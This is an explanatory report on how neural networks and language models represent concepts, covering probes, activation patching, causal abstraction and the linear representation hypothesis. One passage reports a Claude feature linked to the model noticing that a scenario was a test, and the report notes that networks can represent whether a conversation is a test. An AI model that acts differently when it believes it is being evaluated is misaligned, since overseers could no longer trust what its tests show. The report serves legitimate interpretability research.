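# How abstract concepts are represented inside neural networks and in program code

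## Networks, programs and the concepts in them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, called parameters, rather than on instructions a person wrote. A training procedure sets the parameters by running the network on many examples, measuring its errors and adjusting each number slightly to reduce them. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer.

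Ordinary programs and neural networks both use concepts, meaning distinctions or quantities that can apply across many inputs, such as "is French", "temperature" or "deceptive". A programmer adds a concept to a program by declaring a variable, naming it, and writing the lines that set it and use it. Nobody writes a network's concepts into it this way. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those mechanisms after training.

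In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares reverse engineering a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program, which is a string of machine instructions without the programmer's names and comments. The network's parameters correspond to the compiled program, its architecture to the machine that runs the program, and its activations, the numbers it computes at one point while processing an input, to the memory. A variable corresponds to a single neuron or to a direction among the activations. The comparison is a good one, but it makes networks seem a little easier to interpret than they are. A compiled program comes from source code in which a programmer gave the variables names, such as "country", while a network has no such source code. Its variables, if it has any, may not match anything people have a name for,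 and it may have no single variable for a concept that people do name.

### Vectors

Activations are vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. The vector (3, 4) is an arrow that goes 3 steps along and 4 up, and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

The dot product compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 12 + 12 = 24. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 12 − 12 = 0, so the vectors are at right angles. Doubling one vector doubles the dot product, but dividing the dot product by both lengths compares only their directions. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Both (3, 4) and (4, 3) have length 5, so their cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

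Dot products also let a network store a quantity and get it back. Suppose the current activation is (4, −3), and one part of the network adds 10 times the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation becomes (10, 5). A later part takes the dot product of (10, 5) with (0.6, 0.8) and gets 6 + 4 = 10, the amount that was added. The earlier content is still there too. The dot product with the direction (0.8, −0.6) was 5 before the addition and is still 5 after it. This works cleanly because the two directions are at right angles. Real activations have thousands of entries instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same.

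### One prompt through a transformer

Take the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A good language model continues it with "Paris".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a word, but a word can also be split into several tokens, or have several written forms that are each a different token. In one of Anthropic's Claude models, "crookedly" is three tokens: "cr", "ook" and "edly". Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of what researchers have found inside networks, lists "champagne" and "Champagne", each with and without a space in front, as four different tokens of one model. For simplicity, we treat the prompt as ten tokens, one for each word.

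Each token then becomes a vector, and the ten vectors pass through the model's layers side by side. The vector at each position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so it works as a shared memory. At the start it holds little more than which token is at that position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for one model, Gaperon, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each position. In Gaperon, the ten-token champagne prompt would be represented by 40,960 numbers at every layer.

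A layer has two kinds of parts. One kind, the attention head, moves information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from that position and each earlier one, takes the dot product of the query with every key, and turns the results into weights that sum to 1. It then mixes "value" vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. In our prompt, a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "champagne" and bring information forward from there. Some heads have specific jobs. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe one that attends from British spellings such as "colour" back to nearby words such as "Australian" or "Canadian" and copies the country forward. They speculate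 that it helps the model tell speakers of different nationalities apart.

The other part of a layer, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at a single position without looking at the others. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) writes it as

MLP(x) = W_down · f(W_upᵀ · x)

where x is the vector from the residual stream and W_up and W_down are two matrices of parameters. Each neuron in the MLP owns one column of each matrix. The neuron takes the dot product of x with its column of W_up, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function f (one common choice replaces negative numbers with zero), and adds that much of its column of W_down to the output. Many researchers therefore read an MLP as a lookup table in which the columns of W_up are the keys and the columns of W_down are the values. A key that matches "champagne" could have a value that contributes "France". The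 match is looser than in a programmer's table, though. A dictionary in code finds one exact key and returns one entry, while an MLP compares x with all of its keys at once and returns a blend.

The unembedding follows the last layer and is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the final vector is that token's score as the next token. The model's prediction comes from the last position, at "is". If "Paris" has the highest score there, the model will most likely output it, append it to the text and repeat the process for the following token.

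In these models, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. *Language-Switching Triggers* notes that only the last position therefore has access to the whole prompt. The same restriction limits where information about this particular country could be. The first eight positions come before "champagne", so nothing there can depend on the drink. If the network derives France from champagne, the result has to appear at "champagne" or at "is", in one or more of the layers. With 32 layers, there are 64 places to look, each with 4,096 unlabelled numbers.

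### The same prompt as code

A programmer could answer the prompt with two lookup tables, `origin` and `capital`:

```
country = origin["champagne"]
answer = capital[country]
```

The word "France" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The first line of the code stores it in `country`, but it is harder to see where the network represents it.

Researchers call these two-hop questions, and they call the unstated middle term the bridge. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses twenty such questions. One asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands (the bridge is France and the answer is Paris). Another asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (the bridge is Simba and the answer is Scar).

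A network could answer such a question correctly without using the bridge, here France, as an intermediate step. A program with a single table mapping drinks to capitals would return "Paris" for "champagne" without storing any country. A network could work the same way if champagne and Paris appeared together often enough in its training data. Or it might combine a general association with French things and a separate signal that the answer should be a capital city, and produce "Paris" without identifying a country. All of these programs give the same answer to this prompt, so telling them apart requires looking inside them.

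At least some networks represent the middle step on some prompts. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where the middle step is "spider". They found a direction for "spider" active in the middle layers. When they swapped it for the direction for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

Someone reading the two lines of code can ask four things about `country`: what its type is (what values it can hold), where the program writes it, where the program reads it, and what the program guarantees about it. `country` holds the name of a country, and the first line writes it and the second reads it. For guarantees, a programmer can in most languages make the program stop with an error if `origin` has no entry for a drink. One short check can also confirm that every country in `origin` has an entry in `capital`, which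 covers all the drinks in the table at once.

The sections that follow put these questions to networks, where every one of them is harder.

A residual stream has no type declarations. The same few thousand numbers can represent the part of speech of the current word, the length of a line in characters, the Golden Gate Bridge and the possibility that the conversation is a test, and nothing marks which numbers represent which concept. Layers write to the stream by adding to it, not by assigning values to variables, so several layers may each contribute part of the representation of "France".

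Networks sometimes look most like code when several of their parts read the same concept. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a Claude model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, each time making the same change to its activations, from "France" to "China". The model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The four lookups had taken their input from one place, much as four lines of a program can use one variable. In the fuller experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, the same kind of exchange did much worse with animals than with countries, and at ordinary strength it never worked with number words. The architecture also doesn't force the parts of a network to share a representation. Two parts could each work out the country from "champagne" separately, a duplication that a careful programmer would avoid.

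By default, a network comes with no guarantees. The unembedding scores every token regardless of what happened in earlier layers. If a prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes a nonexistent drink, some token still gets the highest score, and the run does not stop because an entry is missing.

Much of the evidence on all four questions comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a concept from activations, and from interventions like the exchanges above.

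### Concept, thing, word and feature

The word "France" can mean any of four things, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion about networks.

France itself is separate from how a network or a program represents it. If France moved its capital to Lyon, a network that had finished training would not change, and the table `capital` would not change until somebody edited it. An account of how a network represents France can therefore be entirely accurate even where the network's information about France is false.

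The concept of France is the distinction a network or program draws between inputs that concern France and inputs that do not. The words for a concept vary by language and spelling, and some are several tokens long, as "photosynthesis" is in Claude's vocabulary. One word can also stand for more than one concept, as "Champagne" does for a wine and a region. A model can also answer in one language while its internal activations match words in another. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). It answered 大 ("big"), but in its middle layers they found directions for the English words "big" and "bigger". Exchanging these for the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to 长 ("long"). This may mean that the model works partly in English. However, their method can describe an activation only by matching it to single tokens, so a more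 cautious reading is that the concept of bigness has its own direction, close to the one for the English word.

*The Future of AI* (2025) surveys "large concept models", which turn each sentence or phrase into a single fixed-size vector, called an embedding, and predict embeddings instead of tokens. In this name, "concept" means the content of one sentence or phrase, rather than a distinction such as "is French", which can apply to any number of texts.

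*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the feature a central yet elusive notion, because some researchers use the word for a property of the input and others for any measurable property, whether or not people have a name for it. In this report the word has a narrower meaning, a unit that some method finds in a network and that researchers propose, possibly wrongly, as the carrier of a concept. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to arrive at such a proposal. Researchers can split the network into components and ask what each one does, or they can start from a human concept and look for the component that matches it.

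On Neuronpedia, a feature at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, has two labels, both written by other language models. One describes it as marking mentions of the country "France", and the other as marking references to France and related entities or concepts. The first label describes something close to a word detector, and the second something close to a concept. Only under the second would the feature be expected to respond to a sentence about Bordeaux that never names France. The same network has another France feature at layer 6. The labels are not enough to determine whether the two features represent one concept at two stages or two slightly different concepts.

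A feature's label can also be completely wrong. Gurnee and colleagues examined a feature in a Claude model and found that the words most closely tied to its direction were "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature responded most strongly to technical prose on subjects such as neutron capture by bismuth, a conference on graph algorithms in Tallinn and a measurement of the Hubble constant, and the model had apparently classed these passages as made up. Someone who saw only the passages would naturally label the feature "technical writing". When the researchers suppressed the feature during an artificial test scenario, the model remarked that the scenario was a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

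## Tests for whether a network has a concept

The claim that a network has the concept of France can mean at least three things: that its activations contain information about whether the input concerns France, that a simple calculation such as a dot product can extract this information, or that the network uses the information to produce its output. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs different evidence. In Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau reduces the study of a network's internals to two similar questions, what the network knows and what it uses.

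### Information in an unusable form

Suppose a courier carries an encrypted letter that gives the date of an attack. The letter contains the date, since anyone with the key could recover it. The courier has no key, so the date does not affect what the courier does.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of someone who intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. Under the standard measure, Shannon's mutual information, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because the measure sets no limit on how much computation a reader can do. The paper proposes a measure that counts only the information a restricted set of functions can extract. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that a network's processing of a text cannot add Shannon information about a label, but can make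 more of that information usable.

The weakest claim, that an activation contains information about a concept, is almost no evidence that the network has the concept. The word "champagne" determines the country, so any activation that identifies the word contains "France" in Shannon's sense, even before the first layer has run. Evidence of a concept must show that the network has turned that information into a form that a later layer could use.

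### Probes and what they learn

To train a linear probe for "France", a researcher runs the network on many prompts, some about France and some not, and records the activation h at a chosen layer and position. The probe computes a score, w · h + b, and classifies the prompt as about France if the score is above zero. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until the classifications match the researcher's labels, while the network's parameters stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on prompts it was not trained on. A more flexible probe replaces the dot product with a small MLP.

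High accuracy could mean that the network has worked out the country. It could also mean that the activation only identifies the word, and the probe has learned from its training labels that champagne and cognac go with France and sake goes with Japan. In that case, the `origin` table is in the probe, and the network may have no concept of France.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on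 the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP could memorise nearly everything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity being easier to read there.

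Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always gets the same label in the control task, so the best model for that task only has to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random labels still depend on the word, and activations encode the word, so a high control score isn't due entirely to the probe. It seems safest to treat selectivity as a warning about a probe's capacity rather than as a measurement of the network.

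A control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes scored higher than these controls by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, and all 50 real probes scored higher than their controls. For a France probe, the obvious shortcut is memorising drinks, which can be checked by testing the probe on French products that were missing from its training set.

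Even a probe that passes every check doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses refusal as an example. A successful probe is evidence that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that anything in the layer causes the model to refuse. The paper finds that researchers often describe evidence of decodability in causal terms.

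### Interventions

The standard way to test whether a network uses a concept is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and lets the remaining layers run. If the output changes, later computation depends on the copied activation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces the method to causal mediation analysis, which researchers used in 2020 to follow gender bias through the layers of a transformer.

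A patching result means little unless the researcher copies the right amount. Copying the whole residual stream at the last position, after the last layer, always produces the other prompt's answer. Copying the whole vector at "champagne" before the first layer has the same effect as typing a different word. To find a variable such as `country`, the researcher has to copy only the information about the country and predict how that should change the output.

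### Causal abstraction

The prediction comes from causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to define when a network implements a program.

The researcher starts with a program and treats it as a causal model, a set of variables each with a rule that computes it from others. Here is the champagne code again, with a second input so that it can answer questions about more than capitals:

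```
country = origin[drink]
answer = facts[question][country]
```

The next step is to map the program to the network by assigning each variable its own set of network parts, with no part shared, and giving a rule for translating their activations into the variable's value. Some parts can go unused. The inputs and the answer are easy to assign because they are the tokens going in and the token coming out. The location of `country` is a hypothesis. It might be certain coordinates of the residual stream at the drink's position, halfway through the network.

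The test is an interchange intervention. The base prompt is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", and the source prompt is "The currency of the country that makes sake is". In the program, the source run sets `country` to "Japan". Copying that value into the base run makes the second line look up the capital of Japan, so the program outputs "Tokyo". In the network, the researcher copies the activations assigned to `country` from the source run into the base run and checks whether the network also outputs "Tokyo".

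An output of "Paris" would count against the map by suggesting that later layers don't read the country from these coordinates. "Yen" would also count against it, by suggesting that the patch carried over the source prompt's question or its finished answer. The source prompt asks about currency because, if both prompts asked for a capital, a patch that carried only the finished answer would also produce "Tokyo". Another check is to use a source prompt about cognac. The country is still France, so the program predicts no change.

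Geiger and colleagues state the general condition as an equation:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

This test uses two maps between a network and a program. One translates interventions on the network into interventions on the program, and the other translates the network's state into values for the program's variables. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the resulting state must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the program with it. This must hold for every intervention the first map covers. Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions for which the network and the program give the same output.

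An average over all inputs can hide the fact that a program is right for one kind of input and wrong for another. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) links two inputs whenever swaps between them succeed in both directions, then looks for tightly linked groups. This separates inputs that the program explains well from those it doesn't.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate such a map with a small network built by hand. The network takes two pairs of numbers and must decide whether the numbers are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The program for this task has a variable for whether the first two inputs are equal. In the network, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, both replacing negative results with zero. For inputs 5 and 3 the neurons hold 2 and 0, and for 5 and 5 they hold 0 and 0. The map treats the inputs as equal when the two neurons hold the same value. Neither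 neuron can identify equality by itself, because each also holds 0 when its difference is negative.

In earlier work, the same researchers found no set of neurons that matched the variable in a network trained on this task. They found a match after rotating the activations, which means describing them along new, mutually perpendicular directions. The usual method for this is *distributed alignment search*, which learns a rotation by gradient descent, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and rotates back.

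For example, the search might settle on the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). A base activation of (10, 5) then has coordinates 10 and 5 along these directions, and a source activation of (3, 4) has coordinates 5 and 0. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives 5 and 5, which rotates back to (7, 1). Replacing one rotated coordinate has changed both of the base's original numbers.

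Drawing on the philosophy of representation, Geiger and colleagues also require that a state that represents something be able to misrepresent it. Suppose a network treats sherry, which is Spanish, as Portuguese, and answers "Lisbon". A program whose table lists sherry under Portugal would match the network perfectly, and judged against that program, the network makes no error. To say that the network misrepresents sherry, as seems natural, one has to prefer the simpler or more correct program even though it fits slightly worse.

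### The triviality objection

Distributed alignment search learns its map from examples, so, as with a probe, a match may reflect what the map has learned rather than what the network computes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, any program for a task can be matched to any network that solves the task if the map can be any invertible function. The main conditions are that different inputs always give different activations, that for every possible output each layer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network has room for the program's variables.

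Consider a program that finds a drink's place in an alphabetical list and uses that number to look up a capital:

```
number = alphabetical_position[drink]
answer = capital_by_number[number]
```

A language model probably doesn't answer this way, but it can still pass the test if the map is complicated enough. The activation identifies the drink, so such a map can compute the drink's number and output it as a coordinate. When a researcher swaps in another drink's number, the inverse map only has to return some activation that makes the network output the right capital, so both lookups take place in the map.

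Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that could not do the task. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The program had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, both after training and before it, when their parameters were still random. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in the random models. A random network also reached over 80% on the equality task.

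*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that false positives are common in interpretability research. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions predictive of social emotions. Similarly, probes and causal analyses can give plausible explanations of random networks. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

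One response is to restrict the map. The strictest choice allows only sets of individual neurons. A looser one allows rotations, which fits the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions. In the Pythia experiments, rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's skill. This supports using rotations, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this choice formally. A linear map will miss any concepts that have a non-linear form, but a non-linear map may find concepts that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

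A search restricted to linear maps doesn't always find a match. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two versions of a model for the carried digit in four-digit addition. The best rotations produced the predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems. However, a failed search doesn't prove that the variable is absent.

Geiger and colleagues reply that a network does implement any program that some map can match to it, since the map gives a way to control the network, but that not every such match explains anything. An explanation should predict what the network will do on new inputs, and a map that stores the answers for its training examples won't. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this, since their non-linear map failed when the training and test sentences used different names. In the champagne case, a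 map that does the lookups itself has no entry for a drink missing from its training examples, whereas a map that has found the network's own `country` variable should still work.

Geiger and colleagues also argue that the suspicious maps are hard to learn in practice, but this argument is weaker. In the equality experiments, the non-linear maps for two of the three programs were easy to learn. Learning failed only for the program that copies the first input and does everything else in one step, and Sutter and colleagues attribute that failure to a map with too little capacity.

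### Spurious matches with linear maps

A linear map is not a full safeguard either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions and make them look like one variable. Their example is a false grammar rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first records the subject's gender, and the second controls the verb, giving "are" when it is above zero and "is" otherwise. "Man" produces (−1, −0.5) and "woman" produces (1, −0.5), so both correctly lead to "is". Suppose also that the map rotates and rescales the activation so that its coordinates are the sum and the difference of the two numbers. The sum is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". Giving "man" the sum from "woman" while keeping the difference the same adds 1 to each number, which produces (0,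 0.5) and changes the verb to "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the network never connects the two.

The researchers found such a match in a Pythia model, where it is harmless because nobody believes the rule. A more worrying match, in Llama 3.1 8B, involved the carried digit in two-digit addition, which other researchers had seriously proposed as a variable the model uses. For 27 + 64, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not produce this change reliably, but rotations followed by a linear change to two coordinates did much better. When the researchers removed those two dimensions from the activations, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before and about the same after they removed two random dimensions. They could also use the carry signal to shift answers by amounts other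 than ten, which a real carried digit would not do.

The removal test isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but it is still useful alongside the swap. A successful swap shows that a set of coordinates *can* control the answer, and removal tests whether the network normally needs them. If a language model still named the right capitals without its supposed `country` coordinates, the "Tokyo" result would be much less convincing.

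## Concepts as directions

Linear probes and rotations suit networks that store concepts as directions among their activations. The idea that networks do this is the linear representation hypothesis, and it combines three claims. One is that concepts add up, so that an activation h is approximately

h = b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + …

where b is a fixed vector, each v is the concept vector for one concept, and each x is the amount of that concept present. Another is that a projection can read each concept: for some vector w, the dot product w · h rises with the amount of the concept. The last is that adding a multiple of v to h changes that concept and leaves the others alone.

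*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, because a network can satisfy one without the others. For example, a probe can read a concept that the network does not use. The paper also points out that "linear" need not mean one-dimensional, since a concept such as the day of the week can take up a plane.

The idea is older than large language models. As Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) recount in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, differed in regular ways. The vector from "man" to "woman" was roughly parallel to the vector from "king" to "queen", so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen".

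### Counterfactual pairs

Park and colleagues turned this observation into a definition. They define a concept as anything about the output that can change in isolation, and they specify it with pairs of words that differ only in that respect. For example, the pairs (man, woman) and (king, queen) define male→female. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. English→French and male→female are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once.

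The definition has one version for outputs and one for inputs. In both, λ is the network's final vector at the last position, and γ(y) is the row of the unembedding matrix for token y, so the token's score is λ · γ(y). For outputs, male→female has a direction if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences point the same way. For inputs, the comparison is between contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The concept has a direction if changing it, without changing any separable concept, always moves λ the same way.

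The output direction turns out to be a linear probe. The model's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is

λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

Reading the concept therefore takes one dot product with the output direction. A probe trained on examples might also pick up correlated concepts, such as gender if the French texts in its training set were mostly about men. The output direction avoids this because it is computed from word pairs. The input direction is a steering vector. Adding it to λ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "roi" against "king".

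### Angles that the predictions do not fix

A model's predictions do not determine the angles between concept directions, which is a problem for using those angles to measure how related two concepts are. Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of four words, and some context gives λ = (2, 1). Replacing every word vector (x, y) with (x + y, y) and every context vector (a, b) with (a, b − a) changes λ to (2, −1).

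| Word | Vector before | Vector after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | 3 |

Replacing each word vector (x, y) with (x + y, y) and each context vector (a, b) with (a, b − a) leaves every score unchanged, because a(x + y) + (b − a)y = ax + by. But the angle between the male→female and English→French directions changes. They were (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles, and are now (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of about 0.71. For any invertible matrix A applied to the word vectors, a matching change to the context vectors preserves every prediction. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it has the same value for both versions.

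The same example shows that reading a concept and steering it can require different vectors. After the change, (1, 0) still reads gender correctly from a context vector, but adding it to a context vector raises the score of "roi" as well as that of "queen". To change gender alone, one has to add (1, −1), whose dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and with (1, 1) is 0. A probe and a steering vector for the same concept are both lists of d numbers, but as Yao and colleagues stress, a change of coordinates transforms them in different ways. Treating them as the same object requires some extra structure to relate them.

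That extra structure is an inner product, a rule for which directions count as perpendicular. Park and colleagues propose choosing one under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular, and call it a causal inner product. Finding it directly would take a huge number of known concepts. They assume instead that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept says little about a separable one: learning that a word is French hardly affects the chance that it refers to a woman. This leads to the formula

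⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how they spread out and in which directions. For the four changed words above, its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying (1, 0) by it gives (4, −4), which is the steering direction (1, −1) at four times the length, and the dot product of (4, −4) with (1, 1) is 0. The formula has recovered the right angle and converted the probe into a steering vector. An equivalent procedure, called whitening, transforms the word vectors until they spread equally in all directions and then uses ordinary angles.

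More than one inner product satisfies the assumption, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest. They tested it on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, translations and how common a word is. For every concept except thing→part, the word pairs lined up with a shared direction much better than random pairs did. They also steered the model by adding concept vectors. After "Long live the", adding enough of the male→female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

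All this applies only to the last layer and to concepts that single words can express, so it doesn't cover "deceptive". Inside the network, how freely one can change coordinates varies from place to place. Yao and colleagues note that in ordinary dot-product attention one can transform a head's queries by any invertible matrix, and its keys to match, without changing the model's behaviour. One therefore can't learn anything about what the model computes from the angles between queries. This transformation doesn't affect the residual stream, so it isn't a reason to avoid measuring angles there.

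### Categories and hierarchies

"Animal" has no natural opposite, so word pairs cannot define it. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) defines it by the set of tokens that name animals, and requires that steering toward "animal" not favour one animal over another. If "dog" had a larger dot product with the animal direction than "cat", steering would make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". So every animal word must have the same dot product with the direction, and every other word must have zero. The value shared by the animal words gives the direction a natural length, which makes it a vector that one can add and subtract.

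A category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} then becomes a polytope, a solid shape with one corner for each member's vector. Hierarchy is represented by right angles. Steering toward "animal" must not change the relative odds of "mammal" and "bird", so the animal vector must be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. It must also be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors. If "animal" were (2, 0, 0), "mammal" could be (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1), each the sum of the animal vector and a perpendicular component.

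The researchers checked this in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated each vector from 70% of a category's words, and the remaining words projected onto it about as predicted. Steering from plant to animal raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, while the gap between reptile and mammal words changed by only 0.06.

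*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same analysis gives similar right angles and polytopes for nonsense categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and for an untrained unembedding matrix. The post attributes this to whitening, which pushes word vectors toward being perpendicular to one another. Suppose whitening makes "toaster" (1, 0, 0), "penguin" (0, 1, 0) and "sandwich" (0, 0, 1). The made-up category {toaster, penguin} gets the vector (½, ½, 0), because that has the same dot product with both members and zero with "sandwich". The difference between "toaster" and the category is (½, −½, 0), which is at right angles to (½, ½, 0), so the hierarchy passes the test even though it is meaningless.

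Real vocabularies have more words than the model has dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the words exactly perpendicular. But random directions in d dimensions have cosines of about 1/√d, or roughly 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, so a cosine near zero is expected by default.

In reply, Park conceded that the first version of the paper lacked adequate baselines, and described new ones. Pairing each category with a random parent gave cosines far from zero, so high dimension alone does not explain the result. Shuffling the word vectors, which makes the categories meaningless but keeps "mammal" a subset of "animal", still gave right angles, as in the toaster example. The researchers then estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The real vectors still gave right angles, but the shuffled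 ones now gave cosines around −0.2.

This answer seems good for hierarchy but much weaker for polytopes. Any four vectors in general position are the corners of a tetrahedron, so finding that shape is hardly evidence. Words clustering at the corners would be evidence, but Park says that in practice the words are somewhat dispersed.

Even genuine hierarchical geometry may arise from word statistics alone. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) start with the fact that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They prove that if this tendency weakens steadily with distance in WordNet, the main axes of variation among word embeddings separate broad categories first, then narrower ones. In a small tree of organisms, one axis separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish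 and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word2vec, which learns only from which words occur together, and in Gemma's unembedding. The geometry is therefore not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for reasoning about categories.

The unembedding also can't represent "Babe Ruth", because the name takes more than one token. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (April 2026), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues looked for hierarchies in the middle layers of four models. For each level and subject area, they fitted a linear map from the activation of a child, such as "Osaka", to that of its parent, "Japan". They ran the maps backwards to get a vector for each parent, then tested these on unseen branches. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

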